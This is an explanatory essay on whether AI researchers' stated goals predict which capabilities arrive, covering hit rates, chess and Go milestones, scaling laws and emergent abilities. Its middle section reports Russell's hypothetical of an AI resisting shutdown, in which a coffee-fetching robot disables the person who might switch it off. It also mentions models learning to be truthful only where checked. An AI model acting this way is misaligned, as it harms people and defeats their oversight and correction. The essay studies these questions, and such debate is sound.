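# Do researchers' stated goals predict which AI capabilities arrive?

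## What it means for a stated goal to predict a capability

Since the 1950s, AI researchers, companies and funders have announced what they mean to build. Some of those things now exist, some don't, and AI systems also do things that nobody had announced. Comparing the announcements with what followed is one way to find out how much stated goals help forecast AI capabilities.

In June 2016, OpenAI (2016) published a short list of technical goals. One was to use learning software to get an off-the-shelf robot to do "basic housework". Another was to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask for clarification if the request was ambiguous. A decade later, only the language agent had plainly arrived. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that agents' accuracy on OSWorld, a test of computer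 tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. The same chapter reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. San Franciscans can now hire humanoid robots to clean their homes for $30 an hour, but Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that a person steers each robot from a central location, with some help from AI.

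### Terms

A *stated goal* is a capability that a person, laboratory, field or funder publicly said it was trying to produce, before the capability existed. Private ambitions don't count, because outsiders can't check them.

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when people set it up well, whether or not it usually does it. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey of what researchers know about the systems behind chatbots, notes that a model will often fail at a task and then do it correctly once the user rewords the request. Asking a model to "think step by step" can help it solve whole categories of mathematics problems that it otherwise gets wrong. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing, and a single success is also weak evidence that the model has it, especially if somebody picked that success out for a demonstration.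 Setting a model up well may also involve a *scaffold*, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act.

*Arrival* means the first public demonstration, dated and checkable, that a system has a capability. Robotics demonstrations need checking because they may show only part of a task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, describes a video in which Tesla's humanoid robot picked up a rubbish bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin. The robot had not taken the bag out of an indoor bin, closed it or carried it anywhere, so the video does not show a robot taking out the rubbish. The report grades each task on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. Arrival falls at about the middle step, where a robot shows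 most of the required abilities in controlled conditions with reasonable reliability, so it doesn't require a product on sale.

An announcement can name the right capability without specifying the *route*, the method by which developers reach it. OpenAI expected its language agent to need "new learning algorithms and paradigms" but did not say which. The change that followed was largely growth in scale. OpenAI's first three GPT language models hardly differed in design, according to Bowman, but the third took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the first.

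*Agentic behaviour* means choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards an outcome with little human direction. For example, a system behaves agentically if it takes the request "get me to Leeds by noon", compares trains, buys a ticket and tries another site when the first one fails, but not if it only answers a question about train times.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage in making a language model. The model takes in text piece by piece and assigns probabilities to what might come next. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. As the model gets better at continuing recipes, proofs and computer programs, it picks up some cookery, mathematics and programming without anyone entering those facts or skills by hand. Its developers test it afterwards to see what it has learned. CSET, a policy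 research centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of such models as "discovered, not designed".

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score might be the result of a game of Go, or a person's judgement about which of two answers is more helpful. Developers choose what to score, so they can target a particular behaviour more directly than in pretraining, though the system may score well in ways they didn't intend.

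A *by-product capability* is one that appears even though developers were not specifically aiming for it. Pretraining is the obvious place to look for these, but reinforcement learning can also produce them.

### Aiming, foreseeing and wanting

Researchers can try to build a capability, foresee it or want it without doing the other two, but it is easy to assume that those who tried to build it also foresaw or wanted it.

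Chain-of-thought reasoning is a model's ability to do better on hard problems by writing out its steps. The people who made GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, surely wanted better reasoning, but nobody had trained the model to achieve it this way. By Bowman's account, users discovered the ability only several months after the model's broad release, and it came as a surprise.

A warning Bowman published in 2023 is an example of foresight without a stated goal. If developers train a model to tell the truth by having people check its claims, and the model can guess which claims they will check, training may teach it to be truthful only about those claims. No laboratory has set this as a goal, and no customer would ask for it.

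Aiming without wanting or foreseeing sounds like a contradiction, and the nearest examples come from safety testing. CSET describes an experiment at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological weapons, some with the help of a language model and some without. The participants with a model were deliberately looking for a capability that nobody wanted it to have. RAND ran the experiment because nobody could say in advance what they would find. (The models did not seem to help.)

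A capability counts as a stated goal only if a laboratory was trying to build it. A forecaster who correctly predicts a capability deserves credit for foresight, but that doesn't make the capability a goal. Forecasters also have a mixed record. In forecasting contests that CSET describes, participants in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, while participants in 2022 came much closer in their forecasts for 2023.

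### Hit rate and coverage

To compare announcements with arrivals, we can sort every candidate capability into four groups, according to whether somebody announced it as a goal and whether it had arrived by a chosen date. Three of these groups already have an example.

| | Arrived | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | A: an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language | B: a robot that does basic housework |
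| **Not announced** | C: chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3 | D: whatever nobody announced and no system can do |

The *hit rate* is the share of stated goals that arrived, or A / (A + B). A reader deciding whether to believe a laboratory's announcement needs this number. *Coverage* is the share of arrived capabilities that had been stated goals, or A / (A + C). It shows whether reading all the announcements would have given warning of everything that arrived.

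Hit rate and coverage can differ widely. A field that announced one modest goal and met it would have a hit rate of 100%, but its coverage might be close to zero. If it announced every goal imaginable, its coverage would be nearly complete and its hit rate very low.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the two measures relate. Of 100 possible capabilities, people announce 20 as goals, and 10 of those arrive. Of the other 80, 8 arrive.

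| Invented example | Arrived | Did not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Not announced** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The hit rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Only 8 out of 80 unannounced capabilities arrive, or 10%. Announced capabilities are therefore five times as likely to arrive, so a forecaster in this invented world should take announcements into account. But coverage is 10 out of 18, or about 56%. Nearly half of the capabilities that arrive were unannounced because, although each unannounced capability is unlikely to arrive, there are four times as many of them.

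A forecaster learns much more from an announcement than from the lack of one. Without knowing what has been announced, a forecaster would give any capability on the list an 18% chance of arriving. An announcement should raise that to 50%, but the lack of one should lower it only to 10%. If five of the 80 unannounced capabilities would be dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Stated goals can therefore be informative and still give only weak support to the *reassurance argument*, the argument that a kind of AI is no cause for worry because nobody is building it.

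### Why the real count is hard

Filling in the boxes for real goals is much harder, first because terms such as "basic housework" are vague. When Rivière and Denain graded six household tasks in February 2026, they judged folding laundry and tidying a bedroom validated in the lab. Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash still had significant limits there, and cooking was at the early research stage. By September the robot maker Figure was reporting that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never trained in, counting a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). That is far above the 12% in the AI Index, but the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and the robots had practised them elsewhere. Figure cautions that general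 humanoid robotics isn't solved.

A judge could score OpenAI's 2016 robot goal as a hit if chores with towels and beds are enough, but will score it as a miss if they expect a clean kitchen. OpenAI didn't specify the chores, a success rate or a date, though its stated hope for a "general-purpose robot" favours the stricter reading.

Broad goals cause a related problem. A laboratory might announce that it will build a machine that can do anything a person can. If that counts as predicting every skill that later appears, coverage is nearly 100% by definition, and a forecaster learns nothing about what to expect next year. A goal should count as predicting a capability only if it was specific enough for an outsider to check.

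Goals also change after people announce them. OpenAI warned in 2016 that "the details may change", and it planned to use a robot manufactured by another company. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed plans to build a humanoid robot, according to Gulf Times' *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026). Altman also said that creating the robot's "brain" is harder than building its body, as Parvez (2026) reported in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*. This could be the 2016 goal running late or a new goal, but treating it as new means the old goal can be dropped without being scored. It is safer to score the original wording at a fixed date. Without such a date, no goal ever fails, because its backers can always say "not yet". Even with a date, misses are provisional, since tests, as CSET notes, can generally show that a capability is present but not that it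 is absent.

Companies have much more reason to remind people of goals they reached than of goals they gave up on. Anyone who works backwards from today's successful systems will find the announcements that led to them but miss most of the others, and so overestimate how often stated goals are met. Working forwards from old, dated lists of goals reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the lists that survive tend to come from organisations that survived.

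The bottom row of the table is the most problematic, because there is no natural list of capabilities that nobody announced. Stanford HAI reports that Veo 3, a video generator from Google DeepMind, could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without being trained on either task. Researchers found this by testing it across more than 18,000 generated videos. This finding could add two capabilities to box C, or one ("modelling how objects behave"), or dozens. The more finely the surprises are divided, the lower the coverage. People also find only the abilities they test for, so box C misses some arrivals, which makes coverage look higher than it is.

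Box D can hold any number of capabilities. If it held 792 in the invented example instead of 72, the arrival rate for unannounced capabilities would drop from 10% to 1%. The fivefold advantage of announced goals would become fiftyfold, even though the same capabilities arrived. Hit rate and coverage don't use box D, so they would stay at 50% and 56%. Claims about how many times more likely an announced capability is to arrive therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about hit rate or coverage.

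### Three views of what drives capabilities

Even a perfect count would not show why announced goals predict capabilities, because the same results would fit two explanations. The effort behind an announced goal may make it happen, or people may announce what already looks within reach, much of which would have come anyway.

One view is that capabilities arrive because people deliberately set out to build them, so stated goals would be the natural guide to what comes next. Another is that capabilities arrive largely as by-products of general training. Bowman comes close to this view in writing that developers have "relatively little influence on precisely what capabilities" future language models will have. A third view is that incentives drive which capabilities arrive, so what customers, investors and competitors reward is a better predictor than what anyone announces.

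## The view that capabilities arrive because people set out to build them

Difficult capabilities usually take money, data and years of directed work. A laboratory that sets out to build one has to hire people, buy computers and tell its funders what the money is for, so outsiders can find evidence of its plans. If all difficult capabilities are built this way, one that nobody is working on is unlikely to appear.

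The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, compared AI with the car, whose inventors did not have to duplicate the horse. Likewise, a machine that predicts epidemics needs no interest in attracting a mate. He accepted that a machine could in principle match the human mind, but doubted that one ever would, because the "sustained technological and economic motivation" to build it would probably never exist. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge for its own kind of problem. If that is right, getting better at recognising faces does not improve chess playing, and somebody has to build or train every gadget on purpose. The AI of the day seemed to fit this description. Pinker called each system "an idiot savant", with little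 ability to take on problems "it was not set up to solve".

### Chess, Go and proteins

The best evidence for this view comes from projects that reached a target they had set. Interest in chess-playing computers dates from the late 1940s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM’s Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*. By the 1970s programs were winning amateur tournaments, but none came close to a grandmaster. The Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* recounts that in 1989 IBM hired three members of a university team to develop a machine that would beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Their existing program lost to him that year.

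The team refined the software and added custom processors. By 1996 the machine, now called Deep Blue, could examine 100 million positions a second, but it lost to Kasparov again, 4–2. For the rematch, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the team improved its endgame databases and the function that scored each position, and hired more grandmasters as advisers. Deep Blue won in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, evaluating 200 million positions a second. Nearly all of this work was aimed at beating Kasparov, and a machine built for another purpose, such as forecasting the weather, could not have beaten him in 1997.

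Google DeepMind's two best-known successes look similar, in that the company announced an early result and later achieved a stronger one. AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, beat the European champion in October 2015. The following January, the company announced that result and an upcoming match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind presented the project publicly in December 2018, after an early version came first in an international prediction contest. In November 2020, a new version won the next contest, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

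| System | Developer's target became public | Target met | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1989, or February 1996 at the latest | May 1997 | 8 years, or 15 months |
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | March 2016 | 7 weeks |
| AlphaFold | December 2018 | November 2020 | 2 years |

The first row has two dates because the accounts that put the goal in 1989 were written after the victory, whereas the 1996 match was a public attempt at it. AlphaGo's seven weeks are the least impressive because DeepMind named its opponent only after the program had beaten a professional, so the announcement partly reported progress. A forecaster could instead count from when researchers in general first wanted a machine that played Go well, which would give decades of warning but wouldn't help predict the year.

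All three projects are famous because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often such projects succeed. They do show that directed effort can produce a capability that earlier attempts had failed to produce.

### Drives that nobody builds in

The same reasoning underlies a common argument against fearing AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the best-known version of it while directing AI research at Facebook. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes LeCun's claim that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct, jealousy or similar emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". The Lifeboat Foundation's repost of LeCun's remarks, *The 3 biggest misconceptions about artificial intelligence, according to Facebook's expert*, includes his next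 sentence, "I don't see why we would want to do that." The argument needs both sentences, because if engineers had a good reason to build in self-preservation, the fact that they had to do so deliberately would be little comfort.

LeCun had gone further in 2016, writing on Facebook that a machine would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" to take over the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, objected that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence. He said the worry was that a machine might harm people incidentally while pursuing something else.

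In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured the ones that survived. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They say people find this hard to see because they descend from primates for whom intelligence was a means to social dominance. LeCun and Zador point to female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

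Pinker had made much the same diagnosis in 2015, writing that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that despots and serial killers are products of one species' evolution.

These arguments are about what a machine would want, not what it could do. A system with no wish to survive might still be able to copy itself to another computer if asked, and doing so takes ordinary skills that customers pay for. Even if LeCun is right that drives have to be built in, dangerous capabilities might still arrive without anyone setting out to build them.

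### General ability without a general agent

Many people assumed that AI development must end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they pictured as a single agent able to improve itself and act on the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers two reasons for this assumption.

One reason was that AI systems that improve AI might almost unavoidably turn into such agents. Drexler replied that AI research consists of many separate tasks, which specialised tools can automate one by one. The technology as a whole then improves faster and faster, though no single system rewrites itself. The other reason was that a general agent would be too valuable not to build. Drexler replied that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service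 needs every skill. A collection of services can still cover everything if one of them is the development of new services. Drexler called this arrangement *comprehensive AI services*, and regarded "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

Drexler used translation as his example of a service. A superb translation system might need to know psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when the text is finished. Making the system better at translation would also make it more focused, because time spent on anything else is wasted. Drexler wrote that components optimised in this way would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He therefore saw general agency as something developers would have to choose to build, and he thought it a poor choice because it was harder to build and offered little that services did not.

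He didn't think services were safe in themselves. They could help people build dangerous agents, and combinations of them might start to behave like agents without anyone intending it. He saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, Drexler (2023), in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, reviewed his own argument section by section. He thought the world still looked like one of AI services, and still knew of no persuasive argument for the superior value of a single powerful agent. But he had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. General agents now looked "more directly accessible than previously thought", and he expected people to build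 them. This weakens the idea that general agency requires a lot of extra work. If one general model already has most of the necessary skills, turning it into an agent takes much less deliberate effort than Drexler had supposed, so there may be less evidence of that effort to notice.

### Russell's reply

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a leading AI textbook, thinks it makes no difference whether anyone builds a desire to survive into a machine. He starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it.

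1. The machine compares possible plans and chooses the one that best achieves its objective.
2. For almost any objective, the machine is less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off first.
3. A sufficiently capable machine can predict when this might happen and what would prevent it.
4. Plans that keep the machine running therefore score better, and it chooses them.

Self-preservation appears at the last step as a *subgoal*, something useful for reaching another goal, although no designer wrote it in. The machine doesn't have to fear death to protect itself, because, as Russell puts it, "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". By the same reasoning, money, computers and information would be useful to it.

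When LeCun posted the article he and Zador had written to Facebook, Russell gave a small mathematical example in the comments. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables that person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the chance of being switched off is *p*, and the time and effort of pressing the button are worth *c* to the robot. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 − *c* if it presses the button, so it does better by pressing whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If pressing takes no time or effort, any chance of being switched off is enough. With *p* at 5% and *c* at 0.01, the robot expects 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 0.99 if it attacks.

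Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty, *h*, for harming anyone. The robot presses the button only if *p* is greater than *c* + *h*. If *h* is 1, attacking is worth −0.01, and the robot leaves the person alone.

### What LeCun and Pinker answered

Much of the argument that followed was about *h*. LeCun said he understood Russell's point but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes. He said engineers could add any missing safeguard later, much as laws and education correct human behaviour. Zador argued that the cost *c* would also be high, because people would fight back.

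LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives, which resembles Drexler's case for short, limited tasks. But the robot in Russell's example presses the button before it delivers the coffee, so a limited task is safe only if the limits also make interference not worth it before the task is done.

Pinker debated Russell the following year in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits…* (2020). He called the survival argument fallacious and gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. These show that complex systems don't always try to survive, but Russell's argument doesn't require them to. The phone doesn't choose among plans. The bee's behaviour serves the colony, and survival, as a subgoal, can be given up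 when that better serves the main goal.

Pinker's other, stronger answer was that stories about runaway machines always give the machine a single goal, such as curing cancer, which it pursues by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. Engineers don't design even simple products that way. A car has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He argued that a system that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be stupid, and that nobody would put it in charge of anything without testing it.

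Russell replied that the number of goals didn't matter, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Russell considers a system whose objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, because doing so slightly improves its score. Testing might not catch this. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong.

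Russell also had a real example. When LeCun said that only very stupid people would put the wrong objective into a powerful system, Russell asked about programs that choose what people see online to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. Both then described the case accurately, Russell as proof that a competent company had already deployed the wrong objective on a global scale, and LeCun as an unremarkable case of a company noticing a bad side effect and correcting it.

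Pinker and LeCun therefore disagree with Russell about whether developers will build an all-powerful optimiser with a single goal, leave something important out of its objective, and fail to correct it in time. Neither disputed that a subgoal can appear that nobody wrote in. Pinker agreed that such an optimiser would be a menace, and LeCun did not contest the coffee example as mathematics. Russell himself did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings and, if necessary, strong restrictions. He wanted people to discuss the problem so that somebody would fix it.

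Russell's argument against the narrower claim that a drive must be built in deliberately is stronger than LeCun and Zador's argument for it. Their account of evolution explains why a machine need not start out with a survival instinct, but a machine that plans can acquire the equivalent from its task. The disagreement has continued even though newer systems have replaced those it was first about. In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", while Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that companies volunteer such accounts because they make good advertising.

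### When a laboratory announces the dangerous thing

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "Don't build one." This is sensible, but it doesn't help once somebody has decided to build one. Anyone who feels safe because nobody is trying to build something loses that reason when a laboratory announces that it is trying.

Aiming at a capability might be necessary for it to arrive, but not enough. If it is necessary, coverage should be close to 100%, and the reassuring argument relies on this. A forecaster who expects superintelligence because laboratories have announced it is relying on a high hit rate. Pinker had misses to set against Deep Blue, including nuclear-powered cars, underwater cities and colonies on Mars, all of which experts had once said were imminent. Someone can consistently think that superintelligence won't arrive unless somebody aims at it and that most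 people who aim at it will fail.

It is hard to argue that a capability won't arrive because nobody is trying to build it, and then dismiss researchers' stated goals as empty talk when they say they are trying. Russell made a similar complaint about a 2016 report from Stanford's AI100 project, which called superhuman robots probably impossible. He found it odd "to defend AI by saying that AI will never succeed in its goals".

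Drexler found no compelling practical value in general agents, but he warned in the same report that, given the "widespread desire to realize the dream of AGI", people would probably build it unless someone actively prevented them. By 2023, he was describing research groups that "aspire to build unitary superintelligent agents while warning of their dangers".

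## The view that capabilities come as by-products of general training

Bowman describes developers as having little influence over which capabilities a language model gains, because many important ones appear unpredictably as models grow. A laboratory that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", in that it can be confident of getting something valuable but can't predict which capabilities it will get. This is almost the opposite of Pinker's picture of intelligence as a set of gadgets that somebody has to build one at a time.

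Bowman's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It could write programs, as its creators were probably hoping. At first it could also teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and OpenAI had to put significant effort into trying to remove that skill. Bowman warns that this part of his survey is more speculative than the rest and that other researchers may not share his view.

At least one senior developer has since written something similar. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed", although he has more reason than most to present the company as in control of what it makes. He attributes AI mainly to one simple adjustment step, repeated many times on an enormous amount of computing power. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

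### How one objective trains many skills

In pretraining, a model learns to predict *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. The penalty for each prediction, called the *loss*, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%.

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at 10:15", and the model has to predict the "15". A model that can only narrow the answer to the minutes from 00 to 59 might give each an equal probability, for a loss of about 4.1. A model that can add times might give "15" a probability of 90%, for a loss of about 0.1. Each training step adjusts the model towards a lower loss, so over many such sentences, changes that help it add times tend to build up.

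The same penalty applies to every other kind of text, so one objective can train thousands of skills that nobody listed. The objective doesn't guarantee any of them, because a model can also lower its loss by memorising examples.

The average loss barely reflects an individual skill. If only one token in 100,000 depends on adding times, a model that learns to add them lowers its average loss by about 0.00004, which is too small a change to notice during training.

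### What a scaling law predicts

The average loss itself is remarkably predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve. For a model with enough training text, the curve was roughly

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. This is a *power law*, which means that multiplying *N* by a given amount always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so the loss falls by 5%.

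The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters, 1.99 for ten billion and 1.67 for 100 billion. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token therefore rises from about 9% to 14% and then 19%. The largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, so the figures for ten billion and 100 billion are extrapolations. The constant 8.8 × 10¹³ has no deeper meaning because it depends on how the researchers split text into tokens.

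Loss follows a similar curve when researchers increase the amount of computation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds an exponent close to 0.05 in nearly every study that fitted a pure power law, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. A later formula, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), is

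L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is never completely predictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments.

OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code. The prediction was accurate, even though it was extrapolated from models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. But a forecast that the loss will fall from 1.99 to 1.67 doesn't show whether the new model will be able to add hours and minutes or draft a contract. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a clean overall trend can average over kinds of text on which models behave quite differently.

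Bowman reproduces results for 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Overall performance improved with scale, but performance on individual tasks could rise gradually, jump, stay level, get worse or fluctuate.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Sudden jumps in ability attracted the most attention. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, after which scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but at about 10²³ operations, so knowing the threshold for one family of models would not have been enough to predict the threshold for another.

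Their most telling case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given only one example. OpenAI's researchers, who knew GPT-3 best, suggested that the model's design or its training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a differently designed model of similar size. Google later got above chance without that redesign, using PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but about three times as many parameters and much more training.

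*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for most of the jumps. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance of getting a *k*-token answer completely right is roughly *p*^*k*. This formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't quite true, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

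Take an answer ten tokens long, and six invented models that improve by nearly equal steps:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column barely moves at first and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would probably score zero, and the next one quite possibly would too. Both would appear to lack the ability, although the second makes fewer mistakes.

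Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication on GPT-3 and its successors. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In an earlier list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, more than 92% appeared under two kinds of scoring: exact match, and multiple choice that gives credit only when the model assigns the right option the highest probability. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

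Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also found that the loss improved in small models whose test scores were still close to chance. But this did not help them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines performance on two large sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Performance began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain point, even when measured by the probability the model gave the right option. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, such as the length of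 the words a model produces. Strict scoring accounts for many of the jumps, including the well-known ones in arithmetic, but some seem to be real.

### Forecasting a test score

Gradual improvement gives useful warning only if someone can extrapolate it. Bowman wrote in 2023 that it was largely impossible to predict when models would start to show specific skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho found considerable support for this claim in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). Small differences in method also mattered. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used some of the same training data.

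By the end of that year, a team at Apple was more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a curve directly to test accuracy:

−ln Q = A / C^α

*Q* is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, and *C* is the amount of training computation. Researchers estimate *A* and *α* separately for each test. The team predicted the accuracy of larger models on twelve tests and was wrong by an average of two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

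These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mixture of training data fixed, left out results less than five points above chance, and predicted the performance of models that used at most 6.7 times as much computation as those they had measured. Progress on a skill can be quite predictable once the skill has begun to show on a test, but it is harder to predict while small models still score close to zero.

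van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have made progress on this by giving small models help. In one version, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence each token that the smaller one chooses. With enough help, models that would otherwise score almost nothing begin to get answers right. The researchers measure how accuracy changes with both the size of the model and the amount of help, fit one formula to all the results, and then use it to predict a larger model with no help at all.

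Researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. That model scored 25.9%. The forecast using hints was within three percentage points, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three sets of questions, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

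Newer methods can also make forecasts with less testing or smaller errors. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) describes a method by Koyejo, Schaeffer and others that matches questions to the model's ability, an idea borrowed from school examinations. It can give comparable forecasts with as few as 50 questions, where older methods might need 10,000. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to predict future scores, and reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, against 3.56% for a standard curve.

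Bowman's claim is therefore out of date for many skills that already have a test, though it still holds for skills that nobody has thought to test. All these methods start with a set of questions, and the hints also require worked solutions or a stronger model. Researchers can increasingly predict a model's score on an existing test, but that doesn't let them predict which other skills it will have.

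### Predictable but not intended

Some people found Schaeffer's result reassuring. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) concluded that nobody needs to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence". Schaeffer was more careful, saying that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

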